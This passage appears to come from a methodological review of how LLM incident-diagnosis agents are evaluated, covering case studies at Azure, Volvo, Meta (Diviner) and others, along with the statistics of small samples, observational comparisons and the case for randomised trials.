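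The team keeps many troubleshooting guides. Each guide explains how to diagnose one type of incident and may include example database queries. With the right guide, a new engineer can handle simple incidents, but complex ones require a year or more of experience with the team's services.

The researchers kept their ReAct agent and gave it four new tools.

| Tool | What it did | Why the agent needed it |
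|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Ran a query, then answered questions about the resulting table | The evidence was in databases with their own query language |
| Guide questions | Looked up facts in 14 of the team's guides | A query needs details such as the address of a database |
| Planning | Searched the same guides for an overall procedure | The agent tended to start on single steps without a plan |
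| Asking a human | Requested information or a manual step from the engineer | Some steps were out of the agent's reach |

The planning tool worked the same way as the one for guide questions. Listing it separately was enough to make the agent draw up a plan before it began.

### The "setting drift" incident

In one incident, a monitoring program reported that a setting on a cluster no longer matched the value on the central server. The description field was empty. The report was a false alarm if no customers were using the cluster. Otherwise, the engineer had to identify the affected clusters and start a job to correct the setting.

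The report didn't show which of these was true, so someone had to query a database. A correct guess wouldn't have saved any work, because the engineer would still have had to run the query to check it. The incident came with a guide containing the procedure, example queries and the database's address.

The agent consistently recognised the false alarm. It took the procedure from the guide, adapted an example query, ran it and read the resulting table correctly. Its first query sometimes failed, but the agent corrected it after the tool returned an error message. One engineer was "amazed by the tool's capability to automatically discern the right parameters".

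When the cluster did have customers, the agent also had to remove some rows from the table, which it could not do reliably. The engineers corrected the filter through the chat window, so those diagnoses show what the agent could do with an engineer's help rather than alone.

The agent did much worse on complex incidents that no single guide covered. It wrote a plausible plan but completed only one or two diagnostic steps before reaching its limit of 20 rounds. An example query might be in one guide and the database's address in another, so the agent had to consult the guides several times before it could run anything. At 10 to 20 rounds per step, a five-step diagnosis would take 50 to 100 rounds.

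Roy and colleagues point out that a longer run would eventually exceed their model's context window of about 8,000 tokens. Two of the 2026 studies described below used models with context windows of a million tokens, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

### What the restricted test could not show

The restricted test used 500 incidents but had no guides or databases, so it could not show how much the agent depended on them. Engineers usually get a database's address from a guide, because old incident reports rarely explain how to perform a diagnostic step. Anyone building a simulated environment would therefore need to save the guides along with the logs.

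Error messages were also useful in the case study because the agent could see from them when it needed to rewrite a query. It would lose this help in an environment that returned an empty table instead.

Diagnosing some incidents required an engineer to reproduce the customer's error or log into a cloud device by hand. Engineers could also supply an address that was missing from the guides. A simulated environment would need a simulated engineer to answer requests for such help, or a record of what a real one found.

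But the study provides very little evidence about how well the agent works. Roy and colleagues do not say how many incidents they used or how many the agent solved. The study had no comparison group of engineers working without the agent, and no blind grading, in which judges would not know whether a person or the agent had produced a diagnosis. Nobody measured how long a diagnosis took either. An engineer who has to watch the agent, notice a faulty filter and correct it might take longer than one who works alone.

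### How little a few successes prove

Suppose "consistently" meant that the agent succeeded in all of five independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
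|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent with a perfect record in five trials could therefore fail almost half the time. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the trials are a random sample of the incidents the agent will face. Five runs on the same false alarm show how reliably the agent handles it, but they count as only one incident. The researchers had also studied several of the team's past incidents while designing the database tool, so new incidents might be harder for the agent.

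### What a case study can establish

These limits apply to case studies in general. Runeson and Höst (2009), in *Guidelines for conducting and reporting case study research in software engineering*, explain that studying something in its real setting adds realism but usually means losing control over the conditions. In their view, a case study can never produce statistically significant conclusions. Researchers instead link several kinds of evidence, such as interviews, documents and measurements, and apply the findings to other cases with the same relevant features. For example, the problem of scattered guides should matter to any team that keeps queries and addresses in separate documents, but not to one whose tools fill in the address automatically.

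The Azure study was exploratory, and Runeson and Höst consider unstructured interviews suitable for that purpose. Their checklists also cover whether readers can follow the reasoning from raw data to conclusions. Roy and colleagues describe their tools and one incident in detail, but readers cannot check how often the agent failed or why. The researchers were also changing the agent while they studied it, which Runeson and Höst would call action research rather than a pure case study.

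A single case can disprove a general claim. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, uses Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes "all swans are white". He recommends looking for a "most likely" case, where the claim should hold if it holds anywhere. The setting drift incident is close to a "most likely" case because its guide contained the procedure, the example queries and the address. The agent's trouble with the filter disproves the claim that a good guide lets such an agent complete any simple diagnosis. Its success with the false alarm is much weaker evidence, since that was one of the easiest incidents it could have faced.

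This reasoning works only for claims without exceptions, because one failure cannot disprove the claim that an agent is right 90% of the time. It can also be hard to know in advance which cases are easy. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of power and planning because rational planning was unusually strong there. Halfway through, he realised that the local business lobby was also unusually strong, so the city was not the test he had intended. Similarly, an incident that engineers find simple could be hard for a model because of an oddly formatted table.

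Case studies are also useful for showing how a failure happens. On the complex incidents, the agent was using up its rounds looking for addresses, which a score of zero would not have shown.

A common objection is that case studies let researchers confirm what they already believe. Flyvbjerg replies that researchers who study a case closely usually report having to give up some of their assumptions. This happened to some extent in the Azure study, where early trials led the researchers to add the planning tool and the tool for asking a human. But the same people designed the improvements and judged the results, so the objection still partly applies.

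### Twelve incidents with driverless trucks

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) later filled several of the gaps in the Azure study with *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. They tested a diagnostic system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks on 12 solved incidents chosen for variety. Each investigation starts with a short ticket and a vehicle recording of several gigabytes. Ordinary programs pick out the relevant data, a language model turns them into a timeline, and several LLM analysts then look for causes independently. If the person who wrote the ticket suspected a cause, only one analyst sees that theory.

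Two engineers who work on the trucks' software compared the system's three best hypotheses for each incident with the actual fix, without seeing how the system had ranked the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if it identified the defect well enough for an engineer to put the fix in the right place. One engineer judged at least one hypothesis correct in nine of the 12 cases, and the other in only four, all among those nine.

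With so few incidents, both results have wide 95% confidence intervals, about 43% to 95% for nine out of 12 and 10% to 65% for four out of 12. More incidents would narrow these intervals but wouldn't settle which engineer applied the better standard. The two engineers gave the same score to only 31% of the hypotheses. As Seegers and colleagues note, a study with a single expert would have reported one of the two results with no indication of the other.

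LLM judges did not resolve the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted a hypothesis in five cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in nine. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on which cases were solved matched those of the more lenient engineer, but it was judging hypotheses it had generated.

The study also compared the system with a single agent that had the same model and tools. The system named a file that the fix had changed in ten cases, at a median cost of $8.69 per incident, and the single agent did so in eight, at a median of $0.94. Only the system named such a file in three cases, and only the single agent did in one. If each of those four cases had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 63% of the time, so the comparison does not show that the system is better. Naming the right file also does not require explaining the failure correctly, and in three cases the system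 pointed to the right file or module but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

Individual cases were more informative. One truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed. It had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search, so it didn't detect the edge. Because of the excess speed, the person who filed the ticket blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses were based on this theory. In the larger system, an analyst that had not seen the theory found the defect, but the system ranked this hypothesis only third.

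But deleting such theories would be a mistake. In another case, only the analyst that examined the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both engineers gave full marks.

### What engineers trust and question

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) evaluates an agent of the same name using injected faults and interviews. The agent investigates Kubernetes clusters and posts its findings in the chat channel where engineers discuss incidents. By the researchers' count, it named the right cause for all ten faults injected into a test cluster, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (see the table above).

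Two raters scored each report for correctness, evidence and the usefulness of its recommended fixes, giving 30 scores. A practising on-call engineer then settled their five disagreements and lowered four scores the raters had agreed on. In one case, ARGUS recommended a command that searched Amazon's image registry for a container image stored on Docker Hub. In the final scores, eight of the ten diagnoses fully met the standard for correctness and two partly met it.

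The researchers interviewed six on-call engineers, who all relied on ARGUS's diagnosis but questioned its recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". Engineers estimated that ARGUS would save 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar messaging faults and two to five minutes on routine ones, but nobody timed an investigation with and without the agent.

The interviews also exposed a gap in the agent's tools. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster could not download a program image. An automatic clean-up rule in Amazon's registry had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to Amazon's services, and its report did not indicate that anything was missing. ARGUS could identify all ten injected faults with the tools it had, so its test scores would not have revealed this gap.

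In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, to rate reports on two real test failures. A single agent wrote one report on each failure, and a group of cooperating agents wrote another. The single agent's report got higher median ratings on all six questions for the first failure, but the group's report got higher ratings for the second. If the researchers had used only one failure, they could have concluded that either approach was better, depending on which failure they chose.

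They also ran both designs 30 times on each failure. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report, compared with 130 for the group, and cost about half as much. It also reached the same conclusion more consistently, though that doesn't show the conclusion was correct. Nobody had independently established the causes of the two failures, so the practitioners' ratings measure how convincing they found the reports.

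The practitioners often valued the log excerpts in a report even when they rejected its conclusion. But they worried that a plausible mistake could influence an investigation long after they put the report aside. One explained that if the agent calls something normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

Whether engineers catch such mistakes depends on how they use the reports. A developer interviewed for *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) liked having a summary and "no need to go into logs". Engineers using the tool described in *Log-Insight* (2026) wanted to check each piece of evidence before acting. The tool's reports give exact figures that engineers can verify in under 30 seconds. An engineer who checks the logs may notice a wrong diagnosis, though skipping them saves more time when the diagnosis is right.

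### Case studies compared with large restricted tests

According to Runeson (2011), case studies are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. The Azure study and the restricted test by Riddell and colleagues differ in this way.

| | Azure team study | Large restricted test |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A small, unstated number of incidents | 48,000 runs on 300 recorded failures |
| Main cost | Engineers' time and building tools for one team | Computing time and preparing the data |
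| Realism | The team's own guides, databases and query language | Prepared alerts and simple lookups |
| Repeatability | Low, because the data are confidential and engineers could intervene | High, because every model can receive the same failures |
| Generality | One team and one model | Six models, but only two systems |

The restricted test is much better for comparing models, but its size can make its results seem more general than they are. Thousands of runs on two systems give precise results for those systems but are weak evidence of how a model would perform at a company with different tools. The Azure study is no more representative, though it did include the query language and scattered documents that make real diagnosis difficult.

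Case studies stay small mainly because judging each incident takes skilled people's time. Running the truck system on all 12 incidents cost about $100 in model use at the median price, but the two engineers had to make 120 separate judgements about the system's hypotheses and timelines.

An evaluator can also combine the two methods. To measure how much scattered guides matter, the evaluator could save the guides and database tables for a set of past incidents and run the same agent on each incident twice, once with the example query and the database's address in the same guide and once with them in separate guides. The evaluator would then compare how many diagnoses the agent completed under each arrangement. The team would have to save the tables while each incident was still open, because the databases may have changed by the time anyone builds the test.

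## Results from systems in daily use

A company that runs a diagnostic agent every day collects far more cases than any case study covers. As in the Azure case study, the agent's tool calls run against the company's own services, but the evaluator must still determine what caused each incident and what would have happened without the agent.

### RCACopilot at Microsoft

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes RCACopilot, an early system at Microsoft. For each type of alert, engineers write a "handler", a workflow that collects logs and other data. A language model then compares a summary of these data with similar past incidents and either picks one of their root-cause categories or proposes a new one. RCACopilot is more limited than a diagnostic agent because the model never chooses what to look up.

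More than 30 teams used the handlers, which had been in service for over four years. Only the team behind Transport, Microsoft's email delivery service, used the model's predictions, and only for some months. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns readers not to confuse the two track records.

Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot's predictions on a quarter of Transport's 653 incidents from one year. The micro-F1 score, which gives each incident equal weight, was 0.766. The macro-F1 score, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.533, so RCACopilot did worse on rare causes. This weakness matters because 163 of the 653 incidents were the first of their kind. Most engineers who sent feedback were satisfied, but the study did not compare incidents handled with and without RCACopilot.

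### How Meta grades Diviner's investigations

Meta's agent Diviner investigates failures in the infrastructure that recommends and ranks content. It has supported several thousand incidents, and alerts start several thousand more investigations each month. It only advises engineers, who decide what to do.

After an incident, Ghosh and colleagues assemble a reference that includes the cause, the affected services and the fix, using records that the responders have reviewed. An LLM judge compares this reference with Diviner's saved trajectory and gives three separate grades. Diviner has no access to the reference while it investigates.

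| Grade | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cause | Naming the specific mechanism that caused the failure | 45% of scored cases |
| Useful direction | Narrowing the search to the right subsystem or mechanism | 60% of scored cases |
| Groundedness | Basing claims on cited evidence with the right source, scope and time | Average score of 80% |

Suppose a service starts rejecting requests because a test is sending them in an incompatible format. A report that only describes the rejections gets no credit for cause or direction. A report that uses current evidence to trace the problem to the incoming traffic gets credit for direction. If it also identifies the incompatible test requests, it gets credit for the exact cause too.

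Groundedness resembles the process scores in benchmarks, but the judge does not need a list of required steps, so it can accept an investigative route that nobody anticipated. An average of 80% does not mean that 80% of reports had no unsupported claims. Two experts graded a sample of investigations without seeing the judge's scores, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with the experts.

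Diviner found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, 30% of memory problems and 25% of failures from experiments with new features. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to missing data. To diagnose a failed experiment, for example, the agent needs a history of which users received which version and when. Groundedness was 80% in one of the eight categories and between 61% and 74% in the others. These scores are hard to reconcile with the overall average, which must come from a different set of cases.

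*KRCA* (2026) reports higher accuracy on a narrower task. Its system, used at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, named the right service and type of failure in 82% of 483 emergencies. These were all problems such as overloaded processors and slow databases, and naming a type of failure is easier than explaining its exact mechanism. *OpsAgent* (2025) reports on a system that had handled 10,492 incidents. Three on-call engineers rated its reports on 150 of these incidents for qualities such as clarity and relevance. The ratings measure how readable and convincing the reports were, but not how many were correct.

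### Incidents that nobody can score

Diviner's 45% excludes incidents that fail a "coverage gate" before grading. To pass, a case needs both a reference good enough to judge the cause and a trajectory with enough evidence to check the agent's claims. The gate applies to whole cases, unlike the coverage of tool calls in a test environment.

This is reasonable, since a judge cannot grade an answer without a correct one to compare it with, but the success rate then covers only well-documented incidents. As with uncovered runs, the excluded cases could all be failures or all be successes, so if a share s of all cases passes the gate, the success rate across all cases lies between 0.45s and 0.45s + (1 − s).

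| Share of cases scored | Possible success rate across all cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 41% to 51% |
| 70% | 32% to 62% |
| 50% | 23% to 73% |

Ghosh and colleagues do not report what share of cases passed, so readers cannot tell which row applies. The reported rate of 45% could also be too high, because some incidents never get a definitive explanation and Diviner probably does badly on those too. But engineers may also write very little about a simple fault they fixed in minutes, and if Diviner solves most of these, 45% is too low.

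Meta could narrow the range by choosing 50 unscored incidents at random and having engineers investigate them further. The engineers would have to do this soon after each incident, before the logs expire.

### Shorter incidents and other possible explanations

For a company, it matters more whether the agent helps engineers end incidents sooner. Ghosh and colleagues measured the time from detecting a problem to mitigating it, which means stopping the harm even if the underlying fault remains. In groups whose own experts had written procedures, this time was about 52% shorter with Diviner's help (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). The estimated engineering effort before mitigation was about 15% lower. In groups without such procedures, the time fell by only 0% to 10%.

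Diviner is fast enough for some of this reduction to be real. It typically finishes in about 15 minutes, and in a recent set of about 100 incidents, it produced its first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes. Meta now starts some investigations from early alerts, before the problem is serious enough to open an incident. In matched cases, this made the results available about half an hour sooner.

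The comparison is observational, though, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that adoption, incident mix, staffing and the quality of monitoring data could explain part of the difference. Incident mix alone could have a large effect. Suppose simple incidents take one hour and complex ones take ten, with or without an agent. If half of the unassisted incidents are simple, the unassisted average is 5.5 hours. If 80% of the assisted incidents are simple, the assisted average is 2.8 hours, which is 49% less even though the agent saved no time. A tenfold gap is realistic, since median mitigation times at Meta differ by more than that between causes.

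Staffing could have a similar effect if the teams that adopt Diviner first also have more experienced engineers. Engineers may also turn to Diviner only when an incident is proving difficult, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. An incident counts as assisted if its record shows that Diviner ran, whether or not anyone used the report. The narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for any of these problems.

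The contrast between groups with and without their own procedures suggests that Diviner needs local knowledge. But teams that write down their procedures may be improving anyway, and the procedures may help their engineers directly.

An older system at Meta supports this second explanation. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which engineers write their investigation procedures as ordinary programs, with no LLM agent. Incidents in which engineers used DrP took 20% less time to resolve on average, and some teams reported reductions of over 80% after adopting it. These comparisons are observational too, and at least one figure is wrong. One team's average fell from 44.32 to 28.4 hours, a reduction of 36%, but the paper lists it as 56.1%. Even so, the results suggest that automating a team's procedures can save time without a language model, so Diviner's 52% should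 not all be credited to the agent's reasoning.

At Kuaishou, the average time to locate a root cause fell from about 52 minutes to 11.8 minutes after the company introduced KRCA. This measures diagnosis more directly than Meta's figure because it excludes repair time. But the earlier average covers failures from 2024 to October 2025 and the later one covers the following months, so changes in the failures, staff or monitoring could also have contributed to the drop.

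*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) shows how easily such a trend can mislead. D'Antonio and Xie ran an agent for 17 weeks with a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services, covering 232 tickets. Most tickets came from automatic alarms, and the average time to resolve these fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 days in the eighth. The weekly average later rose to 8.8 days. Over the first phase, the average works out at 4.2 days per alarm ticket, compared with 4.7 in the second. The agent usually posted its first comment within 36 seconds, so most of the resolution time must have been spent on something other than waiting for that comment. They say they would have liked to measure the time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not record it.

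A comparison group can help separate a tool's effect from changes that affect everyone. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied Microsoft Security Copilot, an LLM assistant for analysts who investigate possible cyberattacks. They matched 89 organisations that adopted it with 88 similar ones that did not, and compared how resolution times changed in the two groups. Suppose the average fell from 60 to 36 minutes among adopters, to 60% of its old level, and from 50 to 45 minutes among the others, to 90%. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives 0.67, so adopters would have seen a 33% reduction relative to the others.

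In the real data, adopters' resolution times were about 3% longer than the comparison group's in the first month, 13% shorter in the second and 30% shorter in the third. Only the third result was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.049). The organisations chose whether and when to adopt the assistant. Some may have adopted it because their security team had a larger budget, which could also have paid for more analysts.

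### Replaying past incidents

An evaluator can avoid differences in incident mix by running two agents on the same past incident. Ghosh and colleagues compared a plain Claude agent with the same model inside Diviner, which adds written procedures, a search of past incidents and rules for handling evidence. Both received the original alert, and the test used saved tool responses where available.

Diviner scored 30% for exact cause, 11 points more than the plain agent (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), and its average running time was 52% shorter. It also scored 5 points more for direction and 3 points less for groundedness, but these differences could be due to chance. The study provides fairly good evidence that the whole package improves diagnosis, but it doesn't show which part helps. No engineers took part, so it also doesn't show whether incidents would have ended sooner.

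For a fair replay, the evaluator has to preserve what was known at the time, including the alert, the tool responses and the versions of the model, procedures and configuration then in use. The evaluator also has to hide later discussion and the incident's own entry in the library of past cases, because either could reveal the answer. A replay cannot recover data that nobody saved, or reproduce the permissions, delays and request limits of the live services.

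Missing data could favour Diviner if the saved responses came mostly from its original investigations, because the plain agent would then more often ask for something that nobody had saved. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often either agent asked for missing data. The problem also arises outside language models. Somani and colleagues write that there is usually no good way to record past incidents, and that an investigation can take too many paths for thorough unit tests. They check new versions of their programs on incidents from earlier runs.

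The replay scores are also on a different scale from the operational ones. The replay score is an average that includes partial credit, while the operational score is the share of cases that passed a threshold. If ten cases each score 0.5, the average is 50%, but the share that pass is 0% with a threshold of 0.6 and 100% with a threshold of 0.4. The incidents and the available evidence also differed. Because of these differences, the version of Diviner that Meta uses in daily work did not necessarily get worse when it scored 35% for exact cause in the replay, compared with 45% in operation.

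### No randomised trial of an incident-diagnosis agent

The most direct way to measure the agent's effect would be to randomly choose which engineers or incidents get its help. Another way would be to introduce it to teams in a random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study of either kind for an agent that diagnoses live software incidents.

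Such trials are feasible in related work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a trial in which some of 162 administrators, chosen at random, used an AI agent for managing rules about who can log in to a company's systems. Accuracy was 48% higher with the agent, and the tasks took 43% less time at the same accuracy. However, the administrators worked on set tasks, whereas an engineer in a real outage faces an unknown fault and other people's demands.

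Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an LLM that commented on their decisions. The LLM could not investigate by itself, so it was not a diagnostic agent. In an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. In the randomised trial, reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians worked without it.

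After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with the tool, which shows how much the mix of cases can matter. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. Better diagnoses did not clearly improve patients' outcomes in the trial, so they may not shorten incidents either.

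*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health planned a randomised trial of a conversational medical AI with patients from across the United States.

Meta could run a similar trial with Diviner, since alerts already start many of its investigations automatically. The agent could investigate every incident but send its report to the engineers for only a random half. If the logarithm of mitigation time has a standard deviation of 1.5, many incidents take four or five times as long as the typical one, and many others take only a fraction as long. With that much variation, the trial would need about 75 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of mitigation time, and about 700 in each for a 20% reduction. Meta has had several thousand incidents.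 The main objection is that engineers would go without a possibly useful report during real outages, which might be acceptable if Meta left out the most serious ones.
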